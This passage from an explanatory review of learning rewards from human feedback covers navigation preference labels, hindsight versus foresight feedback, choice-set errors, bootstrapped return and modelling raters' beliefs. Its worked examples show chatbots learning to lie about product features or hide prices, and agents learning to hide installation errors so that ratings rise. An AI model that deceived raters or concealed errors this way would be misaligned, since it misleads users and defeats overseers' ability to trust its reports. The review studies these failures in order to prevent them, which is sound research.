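| Real robot reached its goal | 9 of 45 runs | 22 of 45 runs | 25 of 45 runs |

The near-collisions are planned paths that passed within a robot's width of an obstacle in recordings the models hadn't trained on. Averaged over the three models, they fell by 49.7% after imitating the winning paths and by 53.1% with the learned reward. The improvement was uneven in the real runs, which used a four-legged robot among pedestrians, pillars and desks. ViNT had slightly more collisions and interventions there after imitating the winning paths than before.

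Better labels explain most of this gain. The models in the first two columns trained on the same scenes with one target path for each, so those in the second column had better paths to copy but no extra examples. The learned reward used the same comparisons more fully but also involved a different training method, so either could explain the small further gain. On the real robot, the difference between 22 and 25 successes could easily be chance.

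But it isn't clear how much the comparisons contributed. The annotators had already said which side they favoured before the fourth path existed, and that path won any tie involving it. Asking annotators to correct the recorded path, without any comparisons, might have produced much of the same benefit for far less work. Seneviratne and colleagues also had no group that judged the recorded paths alone. Their results are good evidence that a person's choice among several paths is a better target than what the driver did, but they don't show that seeing alternatives makes people better judges of the recorded path.

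### RLHS: feedback after the consequences

A rater who sees two answers may still have to guess what will follow from each, and a chatbot can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; Findings of ACL 2026) studies chatbots that advise people on what to buy. It distinguishes *foresight* feedback, which a rater gives straight after the conversation by predicting how things will turn out, from *hindsight* feedback, which the rater gives after seeing what happened. A language model simulates the consequences, which is why the method is called "Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation".

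Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none in the shop has it. Buying one is worth −1 to the shopper and leaving is worth 0. If a chatbot falsely says that one model has 8K, the shopper buys it and expects a benefit of 1. Foresight feedback is based on that expectation, so the lie gets 1 and the truth gets 0. Hindsight feedback comes after the shopper has discovered the real resolution, so the lie gets −1 and the truth still gets 0.

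Even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to lie, as long as it predicts the consequences without relying on the chatbot's claims, for instance because its instructions leave out the conversation. A false claim can then change what the shopper does, but not how the purchase turns out.

How far ahead the rater can see also matters. If the rater sees N further steps, Liang and colleagues show that the difference in value between two outcomes can be wrong by at most:

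γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N is 0 and about 1.1 when N is 20. The limit applies to true consequences, so simulation errors add to it.

In their main experiments, one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, the rater and the simulator. The researchers scored each decision from −1, for buying something that lacked the required feature, to 1, for buying the cheapest suitable item, with 0 for leaving without buying. They converted ratings to the same scale. A small chatbot trained on foresight feedback earned an average rating of 0.97, but its shoppers' decisions averaged −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating averaged 0.41 and the decisions 0.18. When the small chatbot's own model replaced Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator, decisions still averaged 0.12.

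The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, assigning half to each. Participants were given a required feature to look for, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot immediately. Buyers then learned whether the item had the required feature, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to return the item.

| | Chatbot trained on foresight | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
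|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned items | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an employer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The other differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each).

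These people tested the finished chatbots but didn't supply the feedback that trained them. Liang and colleagues had 30 other people compare two shops' chatbots in each of 10 scenarios, to show that the language model was a fair substitute for human raters. The majority agreed with the model every time. That is encouraging, but it would happen about one time in 20 even if the true rate of agreement were only 74%. The printed instructions for this comparison don't mention outcomes, so the check apparently concerned foresight feedback.

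### The items nobody bought

Buyers in the human study learned more about the item they had bought but not about the others, and people who bought nothing got no new information. So with hindsight, raters knew how their choice had turned out, but not what the best available choice would have been.

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a simulated shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A was $950 and B was $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only option A was suitable, and the shopper bought it. Since the racks did adjust, the shopper would have had no complaint in hindsight, despite paying $180 too much. The researchers call this a failure of *partial* hindsight and warn that it could still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices.

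In the paper's simulations with *oracle* hindsight, where the rater has all the information, ratings matched the real value of decisions more closely. The paper doesn't report a human study of this version.

A chatbot that is too discouraging goes unpenalized for the same reason. If it wrongly says that nothing in the shop has 8K, the shopper leaves and never finds out. Even the researchers' measure scores that decision 0, the same as leaving a shop that really had nothing suitable. Showing raters how the chosen option turned out removes the reward for overselling it, but raters need to know about the other options to notice that the chatbot concealed a better one.

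### New ways to mislead a rater

Showing raters an alternative can give them a false belief about what the agent could have done. If an employer shows a rater the parcel robot's 8-minute trip from the week before the bridge closed, today's 12-minute trip will look slow. Similarly, a chatbot without web access will look worse next to a reference answer written by an expert with a web browser. CHOP's annotators judged paths drawn on a photograph, and a rotated path may begin with a sharper turn than the robot can make. If annotators prefer that path, the robot learns to attempt a turn it can't make.

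A simulator can make this mistake too. One with an old map would predict a quick trip across the closed bridge, and every rater who saw the prediction would reward the wrong route. The robot would learn the simulator's error even though it had no incentive to deceive anyone.

Whoever picks the alternatives also influences the verdict, even if all the alternatives are feasible. Hsee advised manufacturers to invite a side-by-side comparison when their product was better on a quality that buyers find hard to judge in isolation, and to avoid one when it was better on a quality that is easy to judge. Bohnet and colleagues' formal model of their results assumes that employers see the second candidate as a random draw from the pool, and they note that the model fails if someone chose a weak candidate to make the other look better. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With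 Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the reversals again. Choosing alternatives at random from what the agent actually produces would guard against biased selection, though a random set may not include the best option.

Side-by-side viewing can also make people care too much about small differences. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued in *Distinction Bias* that people who compare options often choose badly because they will later experience only one. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. People who compared book sales of 80 and 160 copies again expected a bigger difference in happiness than people who considered one figure at a time. FORRT's catalogue of replications records the overall result as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*. A chatbot's users usually see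 one answer, so they may never notice a difference that decided the rater's preference.

Raters who see the outcome can also reward luck. Suppose a chatbot can recommend a laptop that works 95% of the time or one that works 80% of the time. If a rater sees one simulated outcome for each, the better laptop works and the worse one fails in 19% of comparisons. The reverse happens in 4%, and the rater then prefers the worse advice. The labels favour the better laptop overall, but it takes many of them to average out the luck. Averaging won't help if raters punish a rare disaster more than its probability justifies.

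All of this also depends on raters using what they see. The admissions staff who were given each college's average grade corrected for only about half of its effect.

The added time depends on the method. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking two translations side by side costs about a third less than a standard method in which annotators mark errors. But the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers, so five answers need only five ratings but ten comparisons. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for GPT-3.5's ratings and $600 for its comparisons, each of which they ran in both orders. CHOP's eight annotators spent about 2,500 hours in total if the two assigned to each scene both judged all six pairs, at four seconds a pair. Real outcomes can take even longer. A shopper may need months to find out whether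 a laptop was a good buy, which is one reason to simulate outcomes.

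## Correcting for raters' beliefs when learning from their feedback

Briefing raters, training them and showing them alternatives are all ways to improve the labels. Another approach accepts the labels as they are and changes the program that learns from them. If that program can account for a rater's false belief, it may be able to infer what the rater wants even from a mistaken label.

### The packet the shopper never noticed

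Raters can be wrong about what an AI could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies the reverse mistake, where the learner is wrong about what a person could have done.

In their example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging. The other is cheaper and duller but contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot assumes the shopper saw both, so it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

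The options a person chooses from are the *choice set*. The robot interprets a purchase with a formula much like the preference models, in which β measures how consistently people choose what they like best:

P(person chooses c) = exp(β × reward of c) / sum of exp(β × reward) over the choice set

Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper is a bargain hunter or a lover of packaging. A bargain hunter gets 2 points from the cheap packet and 0 from the flashy one, and a packaging lover gets the reverse. With β = 1, the purchase of the flashy packet leads to these conclusions:

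| Choice set the robot assumes | Chance that a bargain hunter buys the flashy packet | Chance that a packaging lover buys it | Robot's new probability of a packaging lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both packets | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Only the flashy packet | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With the correct choice set, the robot learns nothing about the shopper's taste, because there was only one packet to choose. If it assumes the wrong choice set, each further purchase makes it more confident in its mistaken belief that the shopper loves packaging, and after three purchases it puts the probability at 99.8%.

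### Which mistakes cancel out

Freedman and colleagues tested the problem on simulated people who demonstrated routes across a 20 × 20 grid containing lava and a goal. A robot inferred from one route how the person felt about lava and about each extra step, then planned its own route. The researchers ran this inference once with the person's real options and once with a wrong set of options. They call the reward lost by using the wrong set "regret", which differs from the regret in Knox and colleagues' preference model. Negative regret means the wrong set happened to produce a better route.

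They sorted the mistakes by how the assumed options differed from the real ones and by whether the person could actually have chosen the best option in either set.

| What the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real options missing, some false ones added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many options | No | 0.228 |
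| Some real options missing, some false ones added | No | 2.059 |

The median was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot's route was usually just as good with the wrong set.

When the person could choose the best option, the losses from assuming too few options exactly matched the gains from assuming too many. Suppose the person would pick the same route from either of two choice sets, X and Y. Compared with assuming the correct set, assuming Y when the real set is X changes the robot's performance by the same amount as assuming X when the real set is Y, but in the opposite direction. If both cases are equally likely, the average change is zero. A wrong assumption can help because one demonstration leaves the robot unsure of the person's goals even when it assumes the right set, and a mistake may bring its estimate closer to the truth.

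This balance depends on mistakes in both directions being equally common, but a robot that always assumes people have noticed everything in the shop will make mistakes in only one direction.

The mistakes in the last row did the most damage, with regret as high as 24.7 in one case. Suppose a person can cross either five or six squares of lava and chooses five, but the robot assumes the options were five, three and none. It has left out the worse route the person rejected and added two better ones the person never had. The chosen route now looks like the worst available, so the robot infers that the person wants to walk through lava.

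If the robot's set includes all the real options, it usually contains something worse than the person's choice, which limits the damage. The peanut shopper, who noticed only one packet, is an exception.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a mistake that a robot might make with real people. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since "goal" suggests an end point. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot assumed that they had considered the lava-free route and rejected it. The regret was 0.666, on a scale where the goal was worth 2 points in the other grids.

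The researchers suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes the most harmful kind of mistake less likely. That advice wouldn't help the peanut shopper, whose robot went wrong by assuming too many options. They also suggest that a robot could ask the person about a choice that looks odd, which would help the shopper.

None of these experiments involved ratings of AI behaviour. When a rater compares two clips, the learner knows that the literal choice set is those two clips. But a similar problem probably arises with the alternatives a rater imagines. Suppose a chatbot admits that its search tool is broken, and a rater who thinks the tool works gives it a low rating for not searching. A learner that assumes the rater knew about the fault may attribute the low rating to a dislike of honest admissions.

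### Separating what raters want from what they expect

A rater's expectations about the future can mislead a learner in the same way. Marklund and Van Roy, whose treasure-hunting example had a rater with a false map, assume that raters add up the rewards in a segment and then add the future they expect from its final state:

score = r(s₀,a₀) + r(s₁,a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V̂(s_T)

Here r is the reward for each step, T is the number of steps, and V̂ is the rater's own estimate of the future, right or wrong. Marklund and Van Roy call this score the *bootstrapped return*.

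The parcel robot illustrates how a learner separates the two parts. The bridge is closed, but the rater thinks it is open. The robot loses one point each minute.

| Clip | Minutes shown | Where it ends | Further minutes the rater expects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Near the bridge | 5 | −8 |
| B | 3 | On the longer road | 9 | −12 |
| C | 5 | Near the bridge | 5 | −10 |

Clips A and C end in the same place, so the rater expects the same future for both. The 2-point gap between them must come from the two extra minutes, so the learner can infer that each minute loses one point. Clips A and B last equally long, so the 4-point gap between them must come from the rater's expectations. The learner can now keep the reward, discard the expectations, and plan with its own map. The bridge is closed on that map, so the learner takes the longer road.

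A learner based on partial return would have no term for the rater's expectations, so it could fit the preference for A over B only by rewarding the robot for being near the bridge.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a learner can recover a rater's goals this way whatever the rater believes, under the following conditions:

- Rewards that add up over time can express what the rater wants.
- The rater imagines every clip continuing according to the same policy and the same rules about how the world works. These may be wrong, but they can't change from clip to clip.
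- In the rater's imagination, the end of a clip affects the future only temporarily. A rater who thinks that one fall would destroy a robot that could otherwise run forever breaks this condition.
- The learner uses the right formula and gets unlimited choices between all pairs of clips, with raters choosing the clip they prefer more often than not.

The rater can imagine any policy, so these conditions allow for false beliefs about an agent's skill as well as about bridges and walls. The learner still needs accurate information of its own, because it can know that travel time matters without knowing which road is open.

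Strong expectations also slow learning. In simulations, Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one rater's estimates of the future by two, four and eight, and the learner needed more comparisons with each increase to find the same rewards. Showing only pairs that ended in the same state sped up learning, especially when the expectations were large.

The guarantee also depends on how raters judge. Marklund and Van Roy worked out what happens when raters use one formula and the learner assumes another. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited labels and a correct map is guaranteed to recover the rater's goals.

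| How the rater judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with a correct map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with a false map | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

No learner in the table can handle a rater who judges by regret and is wrong about where actions lead. Such a rater scores an action by where they believe it leads, even if the clip shows it leading somewhere else. In the treasure example, the rater approves of moving left at the left edge, although the clip shows the robot stuck against a wall. A rater who judged by bootstrapped return would instead consider the robot's prospects from where it ended up.

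Real raters seem to fall between these formulas, since people in the delivery game gave the start of a segment some weight, but less than regret requires. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a separate term for the starting state, but they don't prove that a learner could still recover the goals with that term added.

### Treating means as ends

Mixing up rewards and expectations can do harm even when a rater's beliefs are correct. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

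The paper's main example has three states. An agent starts in a common state, where it earns nothing and tends to stay for a long time. It then reaches a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move to a valuable goal, after which it returns to the common state.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the agent spends 50 steps on average in the common state. Each full round takes 52 steps and earns 19 points. Now suppose raters approve when the agent reaches the stepping stone, so the learner mistakenly gives that state a reward of +1.

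| Average reward per step | Agent keeps going to the goal | Agent stays on the stepping stone |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.37 | −1 |
| Learned rewards | 0.40 | 1 |

An agent trained on the learned rewards stays on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible result under the true rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixing of rewards and expectations causes this if the goal is valuable enough and revisiting it is hard enough.

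They also prove that ordinary reward learning can cause the mixing. If raters judge by bootstrapped return and compare single steps from the same state, but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, the learner mistakes each state's whole expected future return for its immediate reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of immediate reward and expected future return.

Using the expected future as a reward is more dangerous than using an exact advantage, because the agent is rewarded at every step just for being close to the goal. With an exact advantage, waiting on the stepping stone would be penalized, since it has a negative advantage.

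Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on learned rewards climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it earned reward whenever a patient resisted a compulsion for a minute, it might keep repeating that exercise and never move on to longer ones.

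Marklund and colleagues warn that perfectly separating means from ends may be too hard. In the stepping-stone calculation, the learner's error was 2 points on a scale from −1 to 20, about a tenth of the range. In Marklund and Van Roy's earlier simulation, the learner's typical error fell to about the same fraction after roughly 15,000 comparisons. The two tasks are different, but the comparison suggests that a learner could use the right formula and still be too inaccurate for a task like the stepping-stone one.

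### Assigning feedback to what the rater thought happened

Bootstrapped return assumes that raters can see what the agent did. In a 2017 simulation, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a robot hand while evaluators watched on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was gripping the ball and gave positive feedback.

Lang and Forré, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the rater thought they saw. If the learner can infer that the rater thought the hand was holding the ball, it can treat the praise as evidence in favour of grasping the ball rather than putting a hand in front of it.

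They describe behaviour as a list of features, each with a weight for how much the rater likes it. A rating is the sum of the weights of the features that the rater thinks are present. Suppose a rater scores three pieces of code:

| Code | What it really contains | What the rater notices | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Working code | Working code | 1 |
| B | Working code with an obvious security hole | Both | −4 |
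| C | Working code with a hidden security hole | Working code only | 1 |

The learner infers from A that working code has a weight of 1, and from B that a security hole has a weight of −5. It can then correct the score for C from the rater's 1 to −4.

If the rater had never seen B, the ratings of A and C would be consistent with any weight for security holes, including a positive one. For the learner to find the right weight, raters must notice each kind of problem at least sometimes, though not every time. The learner also has to detect when raters miss a problem, so it must be able to find the hole in C on its own.

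### When the rater's view leaves two explanations

Even with an exact model of a rater's beliefs, a learner may lack the information it needs. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an earlier paper by Lang and colleagues, gives an example in which an agent installs software and can hide any error messages, while the rater sees only a log.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible error −5, a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. Installation succeeds half the time. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden error and a 90% chance that the agent didn't try. The rater scores such a log at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

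| What the agent does | True average | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. The paper calls this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent's work looks better than it is. In this example, the agent benefits from hiding errors unless the rater thinks that more than 83% of silent logs come from runs with a hidden error.

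Too much suspicion causes a different problem, which the researchers call *overjustification*. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious rater assumes the agent didn't try. The agent learns to print a long log proving that it did, even though the rater would prefer not to read it. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

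A learner that accounts for the 10% estimate still has only one rating, −0.6, for two possible events. Values of −6 for a hidden error and 0 for not trying would produce that rating, but so would +3 and −1. More ratings of silent logs wouldn't show which pair is right. A learner that settled on the second pair would teach the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

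The researchers tested the idea on a simulated rater in four versions of these tasks. A learner that allowed for the rater's limited view found the best policy in three, and a standard learner found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, since they had shown theoretically that the feedback didn't contain enough information. They also proved that small errors in the learner's model of the rater lead to only small errors in the result, provided the feedback has a single possible explanation.

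### Using AI models to represent raters' beliefs

Nobody can write down everything a rater believes about a long piece of AI behaviour, so Lang and Forré suggest using foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. These models represent their input as long lists of numbers, and other researchers have found that simple calculations on these numbers can often pick out concepts that people recognise.

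The method would use two versions of a model:

1. One version reads what the rater saw and represents it as the rater would have understood it.
2. The learner finds weights that turn this version's internal numbers into the rater's actual scores.
3. A second, highly capable version reads everything the agent did.
4. The learner applies the same weights to the second version's numbers to estimate what the rater would have thought with a full understanding.

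The hardest part is making a model understand something as a rater would. If the rater only lacks information, the same model could read only what the rater sees. If the rater also lacks expertise, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a copy from earlier in its training, which might have similar blind spots.

Either method could fail. A model told to think like a person may change its answers without changing its internal numbers, and researchers studying lie detection have found that the truth can sometimes be read from those numbers even when the model's answer is false. An early copy of a model may miss different things than a human rater would. Lang and Forré call this part of the proposal speculative and did not test it.

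The model doesn't need to use exactly the same concepts as the rater. A richer set of features provably also works if it can express everything the rater cares about and believes, and if the feedback still has only one explanation. But a richer set has more weights to determine, so the feedback may leave more of them uncertain.

### Why false beliefs can still ruin a policy

Marklund and Van Roy's result seems to conflict with the driving study, where Dandekar and colleagues showed that a false belief about an agent's skill can lead to a worse policy. The results differ mainly because the learners use the labels differently.

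In the fork example, an overconfident rater valued the risky path at 6 points when it was worth −4. An agent trained to copy the rater's choice at the fork takes the risky path.

A learner that also has labels for the end of the path can do better. The rater expected the path to yield 6 points, so a success, worth 10, is scored as 4 points better than expected, and a failure, worth −10, as 16 points worse. With the agent's real error rate of 70%, these scores average 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−16) = −10. Adding this to the 6 points at the fork gives −4, the true value of the risky path. The rater's overconfidence raised the score at the fork by 10 and lowered each later score by 10.

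Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this. If the rater understands how the world works, total advantages rank policies correctly, whatever policy the rater imagines the agent following. The result also requires that the labels cover the later steps and that the learner plan the whole trip using the agent's real abilities. In Dandekar and colleagues' theorem, raters compare single steps and the agent then takes the action that the labels favour, so the raters' misjudgment of the agent's skill directly affects the policy.

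False beliefs about the world are harder to correct if raters judge by regret. A rater who thinks the bridge is open may approve of driving up to the barrier, because a good driver would do that if the bridge were open. The later labels then repeat the mistake made at the fork.

Dandekar and colleagues also note that if labels are unlimited and free of noise, and the agent can learn any policy, raters should imagine it behaving perfectly rather than allow for its weaknesses. Their warning applies to the usual situation, where labels are limited or the agent can't learn the best policy.

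Chatbot training usually has no later labels to offset an early misjudgment. If a rater approves of a recommendation because they expect the product to work, the learner can't separate that expectation from what the rater values. Hindsight feedback avoids this problem by having raters judge an outcome instead of relying on their expectations.

### Correcting the raters or the learner

An employer can correct the raters, which requires knowing what the AI could have done, or correct the learner, which requires knowing what the raters believed. When a search tool is broken, correcting the raters is easier, because the employer can check the tool's records and add a line to the instructions. Working out which raters had assumed that the tool worked would take much more effort. Briefing the raters is less useful when the AI understands the task better than anyone who could write the briefing,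 and the employer may then have to correct the learner.

The employer can also apply a correction in the learner to old labels, and it doesn't rely on raters following instructions. But the employer still has to know how much raters have already adjusted for a problem. Suppose briefed raters add back only 2 of the 4 points that an answer lost to a broken tool. If the learner treats their scores as fully corrected, the answer's score stays 2 points too low, and if it treats them as uncorrected, it adds 4 more points and the score ends up 2 points too high.

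Correcting for a rater's beliefs can also lead a learner to dismiss a valid complaint. Suppose a rater marks down the parcel robot for taking the longer road because that road passes a school at closing time. A learner that assumes the rater thought the bridge was open would dismiss the low score as a mistake. Briefing the rater avoids this risk, because the rater can read that the bridge is closed and still object to the route past the school.

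The evidence for correcting raters is limited, but some of it comes from real people, which makes it stronger than the evidence for correcting the learner. The experiments on correcting the learner used simulated people whose beliefs the researchers chose. None of this work compares the two remedies on the same raters and task.

Raters could answer a short question about which tools or routes they thought were available, which would give the learner direct evidence of their beliefs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* mentions another possibility, combining many cheap labels from raters with a limited view and a few expensive ones from raters who see everything. The expensive labels could show whether raters mind a hidden error, which ratings of a log that omits the error can't show, however many are collected.

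Comparing clips that share both a starting state and a final state can reduce the problem without any model of raters' beliefs, because only the rewards in between should affect which clip raters prefer. Two recorded trips from the depot to the same door meet this requirement. Research projects and long conversations are harder to match this way, because two attempts rarely end in the same state.
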